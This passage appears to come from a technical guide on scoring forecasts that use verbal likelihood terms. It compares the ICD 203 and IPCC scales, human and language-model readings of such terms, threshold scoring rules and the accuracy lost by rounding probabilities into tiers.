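The ICD 203 ranges are separate, so a probability of 90% has one correct term, "very likely". Most of the IPCC's ranges are nested. Its "likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain", and its "more likely than not" covers anything above 50%. An author who thinks an outcome has a 95% chance could therefore correctly write "more likely than not", "likely" or "very likely".

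That freedom is a problem for scoring, since a directive should tell the forecaster which answer to give. It also weakens calibration checks. If 96% of a model's "likely" events happen, the model passes under the IPCC's definition, even though it should have used a stronger word for many of them. An evaluator can fix both problems by adding the instruction "use the narrowest range that contains your probability". "Likely" then covers 66 to 90%, which matches the European Food Safety Authority's definition, according to the comparison of scales in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

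ICD 203 also needs small fixes, which the prompt should include. A probability of exactly 80% belongs to two terms, and no term covers probabilities below 1% or above 99%.

### How well readers follow the definitions

Wintle and colleagues gave people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. The other groups could open a table of ICD 203 definitions, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the word. The researchers counted how often people's best estimates fell inside the official range. They also asked for a minimum and a maximum, and measured how much that range overlapped the official one.

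| Format | Best estimate inside the range | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 59% | 32% |
| Link to a table | 64% | 39% |
| Pop-up range | 65% | 40% |
| Range in brackets | 82% | 66% |

The table and the pop-up did little, partly because only about half of the people who had them used them.

Readers follow the IPCC's scale less well. In the study by Budescu and colleagues, readers' best estimates fell inside the official ranges 21% of the time with no definitions, 19% with a table and 30% with the range in brackets. Nesting may be part of the reason, but the two studies also used different people, topics and ranges. In the health review, the average reading of "very likely" was 84%. That is inside the ICD 203 range but below the IPCC's, which starts at 90%, so some readers would miss the IPCC's range even if its ranges weren't nested.

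Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a vocabulary from readers' own usage and found it more effective than the IPCC's. One of their methods sets the boundary between two neighboring terms at the probability that equal numbers of people would describe with each term.

Small changes in presentation also help. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that people read the IPCC's terms less cautiously when they see both ends of the range ("66–100%" instead of ">66%"). The food-safety guidance describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues in which people read "20% chance (unlikely)" in a more balanced way than "unlikely (20% chance)", apparently because they give most weight to what comes first.

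### How language models read the words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, what probability each of eleven expressions conveys. They asked about each expression ten times, without tying it to an event. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave similar numbers to people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the others, they tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

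The models' readings of "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, compared with 85 for the human averages, which date from 1990. In the newer survey by Wintle and colleagues, the two words on their own add up to 97, so the models may be closer to present-day readers than the 1990 comparison suggests.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it sometimes introduced new errors. At least once, GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning led it to assign "impossible" a probability of 90%. Another small model assigned "almost certain" a probability of 1% after estimating how often anyone would type the exact text of the prompt.

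To test whether each model used words consistently, the researchers gave it a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word. In a separate query, they asked what number that word stood for. They did this 150 times per model and averaged the distance between the two numbers. A model that always ended at 50, whatever the input, would be off by about 25 points on average.

| Model | Average round-trip error |
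|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 points |

Some error is unavoidable, because a model with only a few likelihood words to choose from has to round. With nine evenly spaced words, a perfectly consistent model would still be off by 2.8 points on average. The best models' errors were not far above that minimum. Four of the 19 models did worse than they would have by always ending at 50, and the link between Mistral-7B's two numbers was no stronger than chance could produce.

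These tests presented likelihood words without attaching them to events. Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues summarize, attached the words to statements and asked models what probability a speaker had in mind. The models gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement than when they didn't, and this bias was much larger than in people. An evaluator who uses one language model to convert another's words into numbers could therefore score a mixture of both models' beliefs.

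### Fitting each word to a model's record

What a model says "likely" means may differ from how it uses the word in its own answers. Duan and colleagues studied the second by comparing models' words with whether their answers were right. The questions covered subjects such as mathematics, science and medicine, and the prompt told each model to include expressions of uncertainty in its answers. The method has four steps:

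1. Collect the model's answers to 300 questions from each question set, and record which expressions it used and whether the answer was correct.
2. Give every expression a value between 0 and 1. An answer's confidence is the average value of the expressions in it.
3. Adjust the values to get the best logarithmic score on those answers, with a small penalty when similar expressions receive different values.
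4. Test the values on 1,000 other questions from each set.

For GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, scoring the likelihood words with the numbers people assign to them gave an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing. Using the fitted values raised the AUC to about 0.6.

On science questions, the published value for GPT-4o's "almost certain" is 0.677, compared with 0.92 for people. For "very likely", the values are 0.355 and 0.853, and for "likely" they are 0.000 and 0.655. The GPT-4o values may be ranks among 32 expressions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because all eleven that the paper lists are multiples of 1/31 after rounding. The 0.000 would then mean that "likely" ranked lowest, which is more plausible than GPT-4o never being right when it wrote "likely".

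Ranks would be enough for the AUC, which depends only on order, but not for a score that needs probabilities. The paper's calibration results also suggest that the fitted confidence is not a reliable probability on its own. Its average calibration error on three question sets was 0.131, and a further adjustment to match observed frequencies cut this to 0.028.

The penalty in step 3 also has a flaw. It measures the similarity of two expressions by the proportion of three-character sequences they share, which is 4 out of 6 for "likely" and "unlikely" but only 4 out of 9 for "likely" and "very likely". The method therefore pulls two opposites together, though the penalty is small.

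A developer can retrain the model to choose different words instead of adjusting the numbers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed. They then trained the model to attach a matching word, such as "likely" for agreement of 55 to 70%. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the match between words and agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

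This scheme measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should call it "certain". The scale, which draws on the pooled human averages, also uses "impossible" for anything up to 10%. In a forecasting test, events with an 8% chance would count as "impossible" but happen about once in twelve cases.

### Asking readers to infer the probability

A forecast often contains more than a single likelihood word. A report may say that a militia "might seek" a confrontation and give reasons, without stating how likely the confrontation is. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues developed a method for such texts in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). They tried it on 14 documents about Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism. Nine came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three came from the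 defense publisher Jane's, and two were US National Intelligence Estimates.

The researchers extracted 237 forecast events and kept the original wording even when it was vague. At least three experienced readers read each document and wrote down the probability it implied for each event, setting aside their own opinions. The researchers averaged these probabilities. Other people, who saw neither the document nor the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened.

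The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 on a measure that is lower when one reader's probabilities are generally higher than another's. But one reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62. When two judges of whether an event happened both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. A usable outcome was available for 187 events, of which 115 had happened.

Calibration was good, with observed frequencies an average of 11 percentage points from the inferred probabilities. The average inferred probability was 0.74 for events that happened and 0.52 for those that didn't. Lehner and colleagues attribute this small gap to the documents' writers leaving out obvious forecasts and mostly covering things they expected to happen. The published counts give a rough Brier score (yes-or-no version) of 0.196. Always forecasting the overall frequency of 61.5% would have scored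 0.237, so the forecasts had a skill score of about 0.17.

The readers did most of their work years after the events, so hindsight could have influenced them. But for three documents they inferred the probabilities at the start of the forecast period, and calibration was about the same. The 50 events without a usable outcome are a bigger concern, because leaving them out made the documents look better if the vaguest forecasts were also the worst.

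Readers can infer very different probabilities from the same report. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had readers infer probabilities for 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, the inferred probabilities differed by 0.5 or more. Readers' own beliefs also influenced their inferences somewhat. A reader's inferred and personal probabilities fell on the same side of the average inference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no bias.

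The reports' average absolute error was 0.416, worse than the 0.302 of a prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies. Stastny and Lehner consider whether this comparison is fair to authors who never gave a number. They reply that asking experts for numbers they don't normally use could be unfair too, and that wide disagreement among readers is evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast. Both points are reasonable, but many questions were also more specific than the text behind them. In the paper's invented example, a passage about possible fighting becomes a question about at least 100 deaths within a week. Still, the error was about as large (0.427) on the 28 questions that kept the vague wording, so the added detail probably doesn't explain the result.

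### Choosing where the number comes from

An evaluator can take the number from any of these four places, and each choice measures something different.

| Source of the number | What the score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary fixed in the prompt | The forecast the model chose under stated definitions | The model may not follow them |
| Average human readings | What a typical reader would take from the word | Ignores context, and fails for "possible" |
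| Readers' inferences | What informed readers take from the whole text | Slow, and open to readers' own beliefs |
| Values fitted to outcomes | How well the words separate likely events from unlikely ones | Hides overconfidence, and needs past results |

Suppose a model calls 100 events "likely" and 60 of them happen. If "likely" is converted to 67.5%, the midpoint of the ICD 203 range, the model's yes-or-no Brier score is 0.246. The average reading from Wintle and colleagues, 75%, gives 0.263, and the midpoint of the IPCC's range, 83%, gives 0.293. Fitting the value to these results would give 60% and a score of 0.240. Only the mapping differs between these scores, so the evaluator has to choose it before seeing any outcomes.

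Fitted values look best on the questions used to fit them. If a model has used a word five times for events that each have a 60% chance, the observed frequency will often be 40% or 80%. Using that frequency as the word's value gives an expected Brier score of 0.192 on those five events, but 0.288 on new ones. Using the true 60% would give 0.240 on both. With 100 uses of the word, the fitted value's expected scores are 0.238 and 0.242, so the problem mostly affects rare words. A model that used a different phrase for every event would get a perfect score on the old questions, because each phrase's value would be set to 0 or 1 after the result was known.

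The test questions should therefore be new and, for forecasts, should resolve after the ones used for fitting. Rarely used words can also get extreme values. If three events were called "probable" and all of them happened, the word would get a value of 100%, and the logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty the first time a "probable" event didn't happen. One remedy is to add some imaginary cases at the average probability people assign to the word. With ten cases at 70%, the three successes would give a value of 10/13, or 77%.

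For a new evaluation, it is best to define the likelihood words in the prompt and give each one a separate range of probabilities. The evaluator should also check that the model follows these definitions by asking it for a number, in a separate query, on a sample of questions. If the forecasts already exist and can't be repeated, a short answer built around one standard word can be converted to the average probability people assign to that word. Longer texts are better converted to the probability readers infer from the text.

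Fitted values are most useful for computing a second score alongside the one based on human readings. If a model scores badly with human readings but well with values fitted on earlier questions, its words carry information that an ordinary reader would misjudge. Ranking models only by scores from their own fitted values would hide this, because a model that writes "almost certain" for events with a 60% chance would not be penalized.

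## Scoring likelihood tiers and measuring what they lose

When a prompt gives each likelihood word a published range, the forecaster can choose the word that fits its probability. The evaluator then needs a score that makes that word the best answer. Evaluators usually replace each tier with one number, normally its midpoint, and calculate the Brier score (in this section, always the yes-or-no version). For many sets of tiers, this method rewards a word that doesn't fit.

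### Where midpoints go wrong

In the ICD 203 vocabulary, "unlikely" covers 20 to 45%, with a midpoint of 32.5%, and "roughly even chance" covers 45 to 55%, with a midpoint of 50%. Suppose each word is scored at its midpoint and a forecaster believes an event has a 43% chance. The correct word, "unlikely", has an expected Brier score of 0.256. "Roughly even chance" has a better expected score, 0.250, because 43% is closer to 50% than to 32.5%.

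A forecaster gets the best expected score by choosing the word whose midpoint is nearest to their belief. They should therefore switch words halfway between two midpoints, which here is 41.25% instead of 45%.

| Term | Official range | Midpoint | Beliefs for which the term scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% | 3% | Below 7.75% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% | 12.5% | 7.75 to 22.5% |
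| Unlikely | 20 to 45% | 32.5% | 22.5 to 41.25% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% | 50% | 41.25 to 58.75% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% | 67.5% | 58.75 to 77.5% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% | 87.5% | 77.5 to 92.25% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% | 97% | Above 92.25% |

If beliefs were spread evenly from 1 to 99%, about 18% of forecasts would score better in the wrong tier. The gain is at most about 0.013, which a person might not notice. But a model trained on this score could learn the shifted boundaries while its readers still used the published ones.

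The method works when all the tiers have the same width, because each boundary is then halfway between two midpoints. Using numbers other than the midpoints doesn't make it work for ICD 203's seven tiers. Each boundary would have to be halfway between the numbers assigned to the tiers on either side, and no increasing series of seven numbers satisfies that condition.

Language-model researchers also use conversions that aren't midpoints. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review, converts "very low" confidence to 0 and "low" to 0.30. A model that is 10% sure does best by choosing "very low", which the evaluator then treats as if it meant "impossible". *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) asks for a number from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("extremely likely") and rescales it to run from 0 to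 1. Dividing by ten would make the lowest possible forecast 10%, while stretching the scale so that 1 becomes 0 would make it 0%.

### A penalty at each boundary

Taggart and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the boundaries instead of the tiers. In their framework, called FIRM (for "fixed risk multicategory"), a tier answers one yes-or-no question per boundary: is the probability above this point? At a boundary θ, there are two possible penalties:

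- If the forecaster names a tier above the boundary and the event doesn't happen, that is a false alarm and costs θ.
- If the forecaster names a tier below the boundary and the event happens, that is a miss and costs 1 − θ.

The evaluator adds up the penalties over all the boundaries, and lower totals are better. To see why honesty pays, take a forecaster who believes the probability is p. A tier above the boundary has an expected penalty of θ(1 − p), and a tier below it has (1 − θ)p. The second minus the first is p − θ, so going above the boundary is better exactly when p is greater than θ. The correct tier is on the right side of every boundary, so it also has the best total. (A belief exactly on a boundary has the same expected score either way.)

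The earlier warning rule, with its penalties of 0.3 and 0.7, is this score with a single boundary at 30%. Taggart and colleagues also apply the score to forecasts of a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67. If both boundaries have equal weight, the penalties are as follows.

| Tier | No lightning | Lightning | Expected penalty at a belief of 20% | Expected penalty at a belief of 50% |
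|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"Low" has the lowest expected penalty when the forecaster believes the probability is 20%, and "medium" has the lowest at 50%, as the definitions require. The penalty for "medium" is 0.33 whether or not the event happens. That makes it a safe answer, but a forecaster who believes 20% and answers "medium" instead of "low" raises the expected penalty by more than half.

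The same method gives a ready-made table for ICD 203, whose six boundaries are at 5, 20, 45, 55, 80 and 95%.

| Term | Penalty if the event doesn't happen | Penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 0 | 3.00 |
| Very unlikely | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Unlikely | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Roughly even chance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Likely | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Very likely | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| Almost certain | 3.00 | 0 |

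The forecaster who believes 43% now expects a penalty of 0.68 for "unlikely" and 0.70 for "roughly even chance", so the correct word wins.

This threshold score is closely related to the Brier score. With three tiers of equal width, multiplying the threshold score by two-thirds and adding 1/36 gives the Brier score at the midpoints, so the two methods rank forecasters identically. With unequal tiers, the midpoint method is still a threshold score, but its boundaries are halfway between adjacent midpoints instead of at the published values. As an evaluator adds more evenly spaced boundaries, the average penalty approaches half the Brier score of the exact probability.

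### Choosing the weights

Some boundaries matter more than others. If a swimming pool closes when the chance of lightning is "high", and nobody acts on the difference between "low" and "medium", the evaluator can multiply both penalties at the upper boundary by four. The total penalty for "medium" is then 0.33 without lightning and 1.32 with it. The best tier for each belief stays the same, because multiplying both penalties at a boundary by the same number doesn't change which side has the lower expected penalty.

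However, weights can change the ranking of forecasters, since one may be better at the lower boundary and another at the upper. Like the rest of the scoring rule, the weights should be public in advance, which also lets forecasters focus on the boundaries with the most weight.

The penalties also show what kind of error a forecaster tends to make. Taggart and colleagues used the version of FIRM for outcome buckets to compare rainfall forecasts from an automated system with those from meteorologists at the Bureau of Meteorology, for 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The directive was to warn of more than 50 mm, or more than 100 mm, if the probability of that much rain exceeded 25%. The average scores were nearly equal, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalties and 49% of the meteorologists'.

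Taggart and colleagues then changed the probability at which each set of forecasts would trigger a warning, while keeping the penalties the same. The meteorologists' forecasts would have scored 7% better with warnings only above 34%, which suggests that they overstated the chance of heavy rain. The automated forecasts would have scored 3% better with warnings above 16%, which suggests that they understated it. An evaluator with a language model's numerical probabilities can run the same check, although the best threshold for one set of questions may not be the best for another.

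### Several events at once

A forecaster may need to give a likelihood for several levels of severity. Many weather services do this with a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) extends the threshold score to such grids. The forecaster names a likelihood tier for each level of severity, and the evaluator adds up the penalties.

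In their example, a service in Sydney warns of more than 100, 150 or 200 mm of rain in a day. It uses four tiers, "unlikely" (below 10%), "possible" (10 to 40%), "likely" (40 to 70%) and "very likely" (70% or more). One forecaster calls the lowest amount "likely" and the other two "possible". The actual rainfall is 136 mm. Rainfall exceeded the lowest amount, so "likely" was one tier too low and receives a penalty of 0.3. Each "possible" receives a penalty of 0.1, which brings the total to 0.5. A forecaster who called all three "unlikely" would have received a penalty of 1.8, entirely from missing the lowest amount.

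The severity levels are nested, so a day with 210 mm counts as exceeding all three. Taggart and Wilke explain the reason for nesting by comparing two forecasts. One gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each, and the other gives moderate rain an 11% chance and severe and extreme rain no chance. If the levels were separate, only the second forecast would reach the "possible" tier, even though the first gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. The same design would suit the question about March temperatures, where a language model could give one likelihood word for a top-ten finish, one for the top three and one for a record.

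Taggart and Wilke tested the score on a million simulated days of a heat-warning service. All the forecasters calculated their probabilities correctly from what they knew, but some knew more than others and some ignored the directive.

| What the forecaster knew | How it chose tiers | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run climate only | Followed the directive | 0.418 |
| Time of year | Followed the directive | 0.188 |
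| Time of year and large-scale weather | Followed the directive | 0.066 |
| Time of year and large-scale weather | Used boundaries that were too low | 0.069 |
| Time of year and large-scale weather | Used boundaries that were too high | 0.069 |
| Time of year and large-scale weather | Picked a wrong tier whenever the final warning stayed the same | 0.218 |

Moving the boundaries by 5 to 10 percentage points raised the penalty by only about 5%, while not knowing about the large-scale weather nearly tripled it. The last forecaster issued the same warnings as the best one. If only the warnings matter, the evaluator can give the irrelevant boundaries zero weight, and the two forecasters then tie at 0.033.

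In a test on real forecasts of rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in 2023, an Australian forecasting system beat a European one under one set of weights and lost to it under another. The test covered a single day, so it doesn't show which system is better in general.

Taggart and Wilke also argue, without a formal proof, that essentially every score consistent with this directive is a weighted sum of boundary penalties. If so, an evaluator who wants a consistent score can choose only the weights. Multiplying severity by likelihood, a common way to use risk matrices, would not give a consistent score.

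### What is wrong with older scores for categories

Weather services already had many scores for categorical forecasts. Taggart and colleagues examined several of them by asking what a forecaster would do to get the best score.

| Measure | Best strategy for a yes-or-no warning |
|---|---|
| Probability of detection (share of events with a warning) | Always warn |
| False alarm ratio (share of warnings with no event) | Never warn |
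| Critical success index (hits ÷ hits, misses and false alarms combined) | Warn above a threshold that depends on the forecaster's record |
| Gerrity score | Warn whenever the probability exceeds the event's base rate |
| Extremal dependence score | Always warn |

With the critical success index, the best threshold for issuing a warning depends on the forecaster's own score. It equals the index divided by one plus the index, so a forecaster with an index of 0.50 should warn when the probability is above 33%, and a weaker one with 0.20 should warn above 17%. F1 has the same fault (see the section on prediction sets, which covers it for lists).

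The Gerrity score belongs to a family of "equitable" scores, which give every constant or random forecast the same expected result. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the Gerrity score rewards a warning whenever the chance is even slightly above 1%, so most warnings would be false alarms. The base rate comes from the sample being scored, so the forecaster has to guess it and keep revising the guess. With three categories, the rule for choosing a category is also hard to explain to users.

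Under all these measures, forecasters don't know how heavily an error will be penalized when they make the forecast. Taggart and colleagues acknowledge that the measures seem designed to look for skill in old records when nobody knows how the forecasters chose their categories. An evaluator who writes the prompt can specify how the model should choose its categories, so that reason for using the measures doesn't apply.

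### How much accuracy a tier hides

A consistent score gives forecasters an incentive to name the right tier, but it can't recover differences between probabilities within that tier. For a calibrated forecaster, replacing a probability p with another number m adds (p − m)² to the expected Brier score, as the first section showed. If m is the average of all the probabilities in the tier, using the tier therefore raises the expected Brier score, on average, by the variance of those probabilities.

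For example, if half the events in the "unlikely" tier have a 25% chance and half have a 40% chance, the average is 32.5% and the variance is 0.0056. A reader who sees only the word loses that much accuracy per forecast.

The same result follows from splitting the Brier score into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the standard split, in which the score is calibration error minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the overall frequency of events. Resolution is the variance of event frequencies across groups of forecasts. Merging forecasts into tiers keeps the variance between tiers and discards the variance within them.

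If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, grouping them into k tiers of equal width adds 1/(12k²) to the average Brier score. Exact probabilities would score 1/6, or 0.167, on average, and always forecasting the base rate of 50% would score 0.25.

| Equal tiers | Added Brier loss | As a share of the total loss | As a share of the advantage over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% | 25% |
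| 3 | 0.0093 | 5.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 2.0% | 4% |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.5% | 1% |

With evenly spread beliefs, the seven ICD 203 tiers lose about as much as five equal ones, because "likely" and "unlikely" are so wide. (This counts 0 and 100% as part of the end tiers.)

Whether such losses matter depends on how far apart the forecasters' scores are. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On the later questions, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, which beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033. If the probabilities within each tier were spread evenly, three equal tiers would remove about a third of that advantage, a loss as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four models. Seven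 equal tiers would remove about 6% of the advantage.

All this assumes that the reader replaces each tier with its average probability. If the reader uses the midpoint instead, the squared distance between the midpoint and the average adds to the loss. This can be large at the ends of the scale. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives many events a 1% chance, and a reader with three equal tiers treats them all as 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest tier. The expected Brier score rises from 0.010 to 0.034, and the whole increase comes from using the midpoint, because the probabilities within the tier don't vary.

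### A test on 888,328 forecasts

Forecasters' beliefs aren't spread evenly, so the loss from using tiers has to be measured on real forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured it using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency.

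The project had assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, and had given some of them an hour of training in probability. Each year it also named the top 2% of participants "superforecasters". Everyone gave numerical probabilities. Friedman and colleagues rounded each one to the midpoint of its tier and calculated how much the group's average Brier score on each question got worse. They used four sets of tiers:

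- Two equal tiers stand for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.
- Three equal tiers stand for low, moderate and high confidence.
- Seven equal tiers follow a scale that the US National Intelligence Council used.
- Seven unequal tiers follow ICD 203.

The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across questions.

| Group | Brier score before rounding | ICD 203 | Seven equal tiers | Three tiers | Two tiers |
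|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For untrained individuals, the losses are close to the theoretical losses for evenly spread beliefs (1.0%, 5.6% and 12.5% for seven, three and two equal tiers). Better forecasters lose more because they more often have good reason to give probabilities near 0 or 100%, where equal tiers are too coarse. The top seventh of the scale runs from 86 to 100%, so odds of 6 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 fall in the same tier. ICD 203's narrow end tiers avoid most of this loss.

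The superforecasters' average percentage increases make the loss look larger than it is, because a few easy questions can dominate the average. On an easy question, a forecast of 4% for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0016. Rounding the forecast to 16.7% raises the score to 0.028, an increase of more than 1,600% but only 0.026 in absolute terms. The median increases better describe a typical question. For superforecasters, they were 1.7% with ICD 203, 10.2% with seven equal tiers, 54.7% with three and 141.7% with two, so the loss is still large with three or two tiers.

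Easy questions don't explain the whole result. With seven equal tiers, rounding made superforecasters' scores worse in every part of the scale, though by only 1.8% on average near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made scores worse in the middle five tiers. In the two end tiers, their Brier scores got worse by 3.4% on average but improved by 0.5% at the median, and their median logarithmic score improved by 7.5%. Many of these forecasters had been overconfident, and rounding pulled their most extreme forecasts toward the middle.

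Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal tiers at which rounding no longer did detectable harm. It averaged 6.1 tiers per question and 11.3 per superforecaster. Training and teamwork were associated with higher numbers, while education and numeracy made no significant difference. A habit of giving finely graded forecasts also made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for other factors. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) likewise cautions that finer numbers don't necessarily improve Brier scores, although superforecasters are the group most likely to use single percentage points.

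The study is limited because its forecasters were volunteers and the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed. More importantly, nobody in the study answered in words. Friedman and colleagues argue that rounding numbers is a fair substitute, because an analyst has to place a belief on the number line before choosing a defined term. That is plausible, but their 2017 experiments found that having to give numbers made national security professionals more overconfident, so people who answered in tiers from the start might have had somewhat different beliefs.

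### Rounding tests on small samples

With few forecasts, rounding can appear to improve accuracy by luck. Suppose a forecaster gives four events chances of 90%, 70%, 40% and 20%, and the first two happen.

| Version of the forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.075 |
| Four equal tiers | 0.078 |
| Three equal tiers | 0.083 |
| Two equal tiers | 0.063 |

On these questions, two tiers score better than the exact probabilities, and four score better than three. Yet if the original probabilities were correct, using two tiers would worsen the expected score by 0.0125. Every event here went the way the forecaster thought more likely, so moving 70% up to 75% and 40% down to 25% happened to help. Chance effects like this cancel out only over many questions.

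In a rounding test, very coarse rounding can also improve the score of a forecaster who does worse than chance, because it moves every forecast toward 50%.

These objections have little effect on the main results of Friedman and colleagues, which average over 380 questions and treat the question, not the forecast, as the unit of analysis. They matter more for the figure of 11.3 tiers per superforecaster, because some participants made as few as 25 forecasts in a year. The number of detectable tiers also depends on the amount of data. People who answered more questions had more detectable tiers, which Friedman and colleagues acknowledge may partly reflect greater statistical power.

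Resolution is even less reliable on small samples. *Who has the best probabilities?* points out that using more bins improves resolution, but some of that improvement can be noise. If 100 events all have a 50% chance and an evaluator sorts them at random into ten groups of ten, the observed frequencies will differ by luck and produce a resolution of about 0.023, almost as large as the smallest advantage over the base rate among the Claude models above.

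An evaluator can instead add random noise to each forecast's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and see how quickly the score gets worse. Under the logarithmic score, the expected result can only get worse as symmetric noise increases, so the odd jumps disappear when the evaluator averages over enough random draws. This test shows how much of the precision in a forecaster's numbers is informative, but not how much information a particular vocabulary loses, so a rounding test on a large sample is still better for choosing tiers.

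### Evidence from language models

In the closest experiment on language models, *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied the confidence scale, which Friedman and colleagues could not do. Dai and Wang asked seven models to answer quiz questions and state their confidence on scales from 0–5 to 0–100. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model did on the questions. A value of 1 means the model's confidence reflects all the information available to the model. The averages below are over the seven models.

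| Scale | Possible answers | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model. On average, results were no worse with 11 possible answers than with 101, but they were worse with six. Part of this pattern may come from the measure, which counts an answer as confident if it is above 90% of the scale (or 95%, in a second version). With the 90% cutoff, only the top answer qualifies on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, while the top two qualify on the 0–20 scale.

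The six models that Dai and Wang studied in most detail used only 15 to 28 different numbers on the 0–100 scale, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92% of its answers. Putting such answers into seven tiers may lose little information because they are already coarsely rounded.

Overconfidence makes a rounding test on these models hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. As stated, these answers have a Brier score of 0.210. Rounding them to the midpoint of the top tier improves the score to 0.185 with seven equal tiers and to 0.168 with three. Three tiers score better because their top midpoint happens to be closer to 79%, although they contain no more information than seven.

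To separate the two effects, an evaluator can use earlier questions to correct the model's calibration before rounding, then give each tier its average corrected probability. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that the group's average outcome gives the best score when all forecasts in a group must be the same. The evaluator has to estimate that average from earlier questions, as with values fitted to likelihood words.

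The round-trip experiment by Petridis and colleagues, in which models turned numbers into words and back, gives another estimate of how much information is lost by using words. If the original numbers were calibrated forecasts, GPT-5.5's average error of 4.5 points would add at least 0.002 to the Brier score, about as much as using six or seven equal tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5's average error of 15 points would add at least 0.0225, slightly more than using two tiers. For GPT-5.4 nano, the increase would be at least 0.07, which is most of the advantage that evenly spread beliefs can provide over the base rate. The models chose their own words, so a fixed vocabulary in the prompt might reduce the loss.

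Neither experiment used real forecasts. A direct test could use resolved questions like the Polymarket ones and have each model give a probability in one run and an ICD 203 term in another. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest ICD 203 term would show how much is lost by using the vocabulary. Comparing the rounded probabilities with the terms the model chose would show how much more is lost when it picks the wrong term.

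## Comparing forecasters who answer in different forms

Scores for sets, tiers and distributions use different scales. In the running example (A 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15, D 0.10), the same belief has an expected loss of 3.25 when reported as a set and an expected Brier score of 0.655 when reported as a distribution. To rank models that answer in different forms, an evaluator has to put their scores on one scale.

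### Three ways to get one scale

Suppose Models 1, 2 and 3 hold the beliefs in the running example, and those beliefs are correct. Model 1 gives the full distribution. Model 2 lists every outcome above 20%, which is {A, B}. Model 3 gives an ICD 203 term for each outcome: "roughly even chance" for A, "unlikely" for B, and "very unlikely" for C and D. Model 4 has less accurate beliefs and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.36, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.18.

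The evaluator could compare them in any of these ways:

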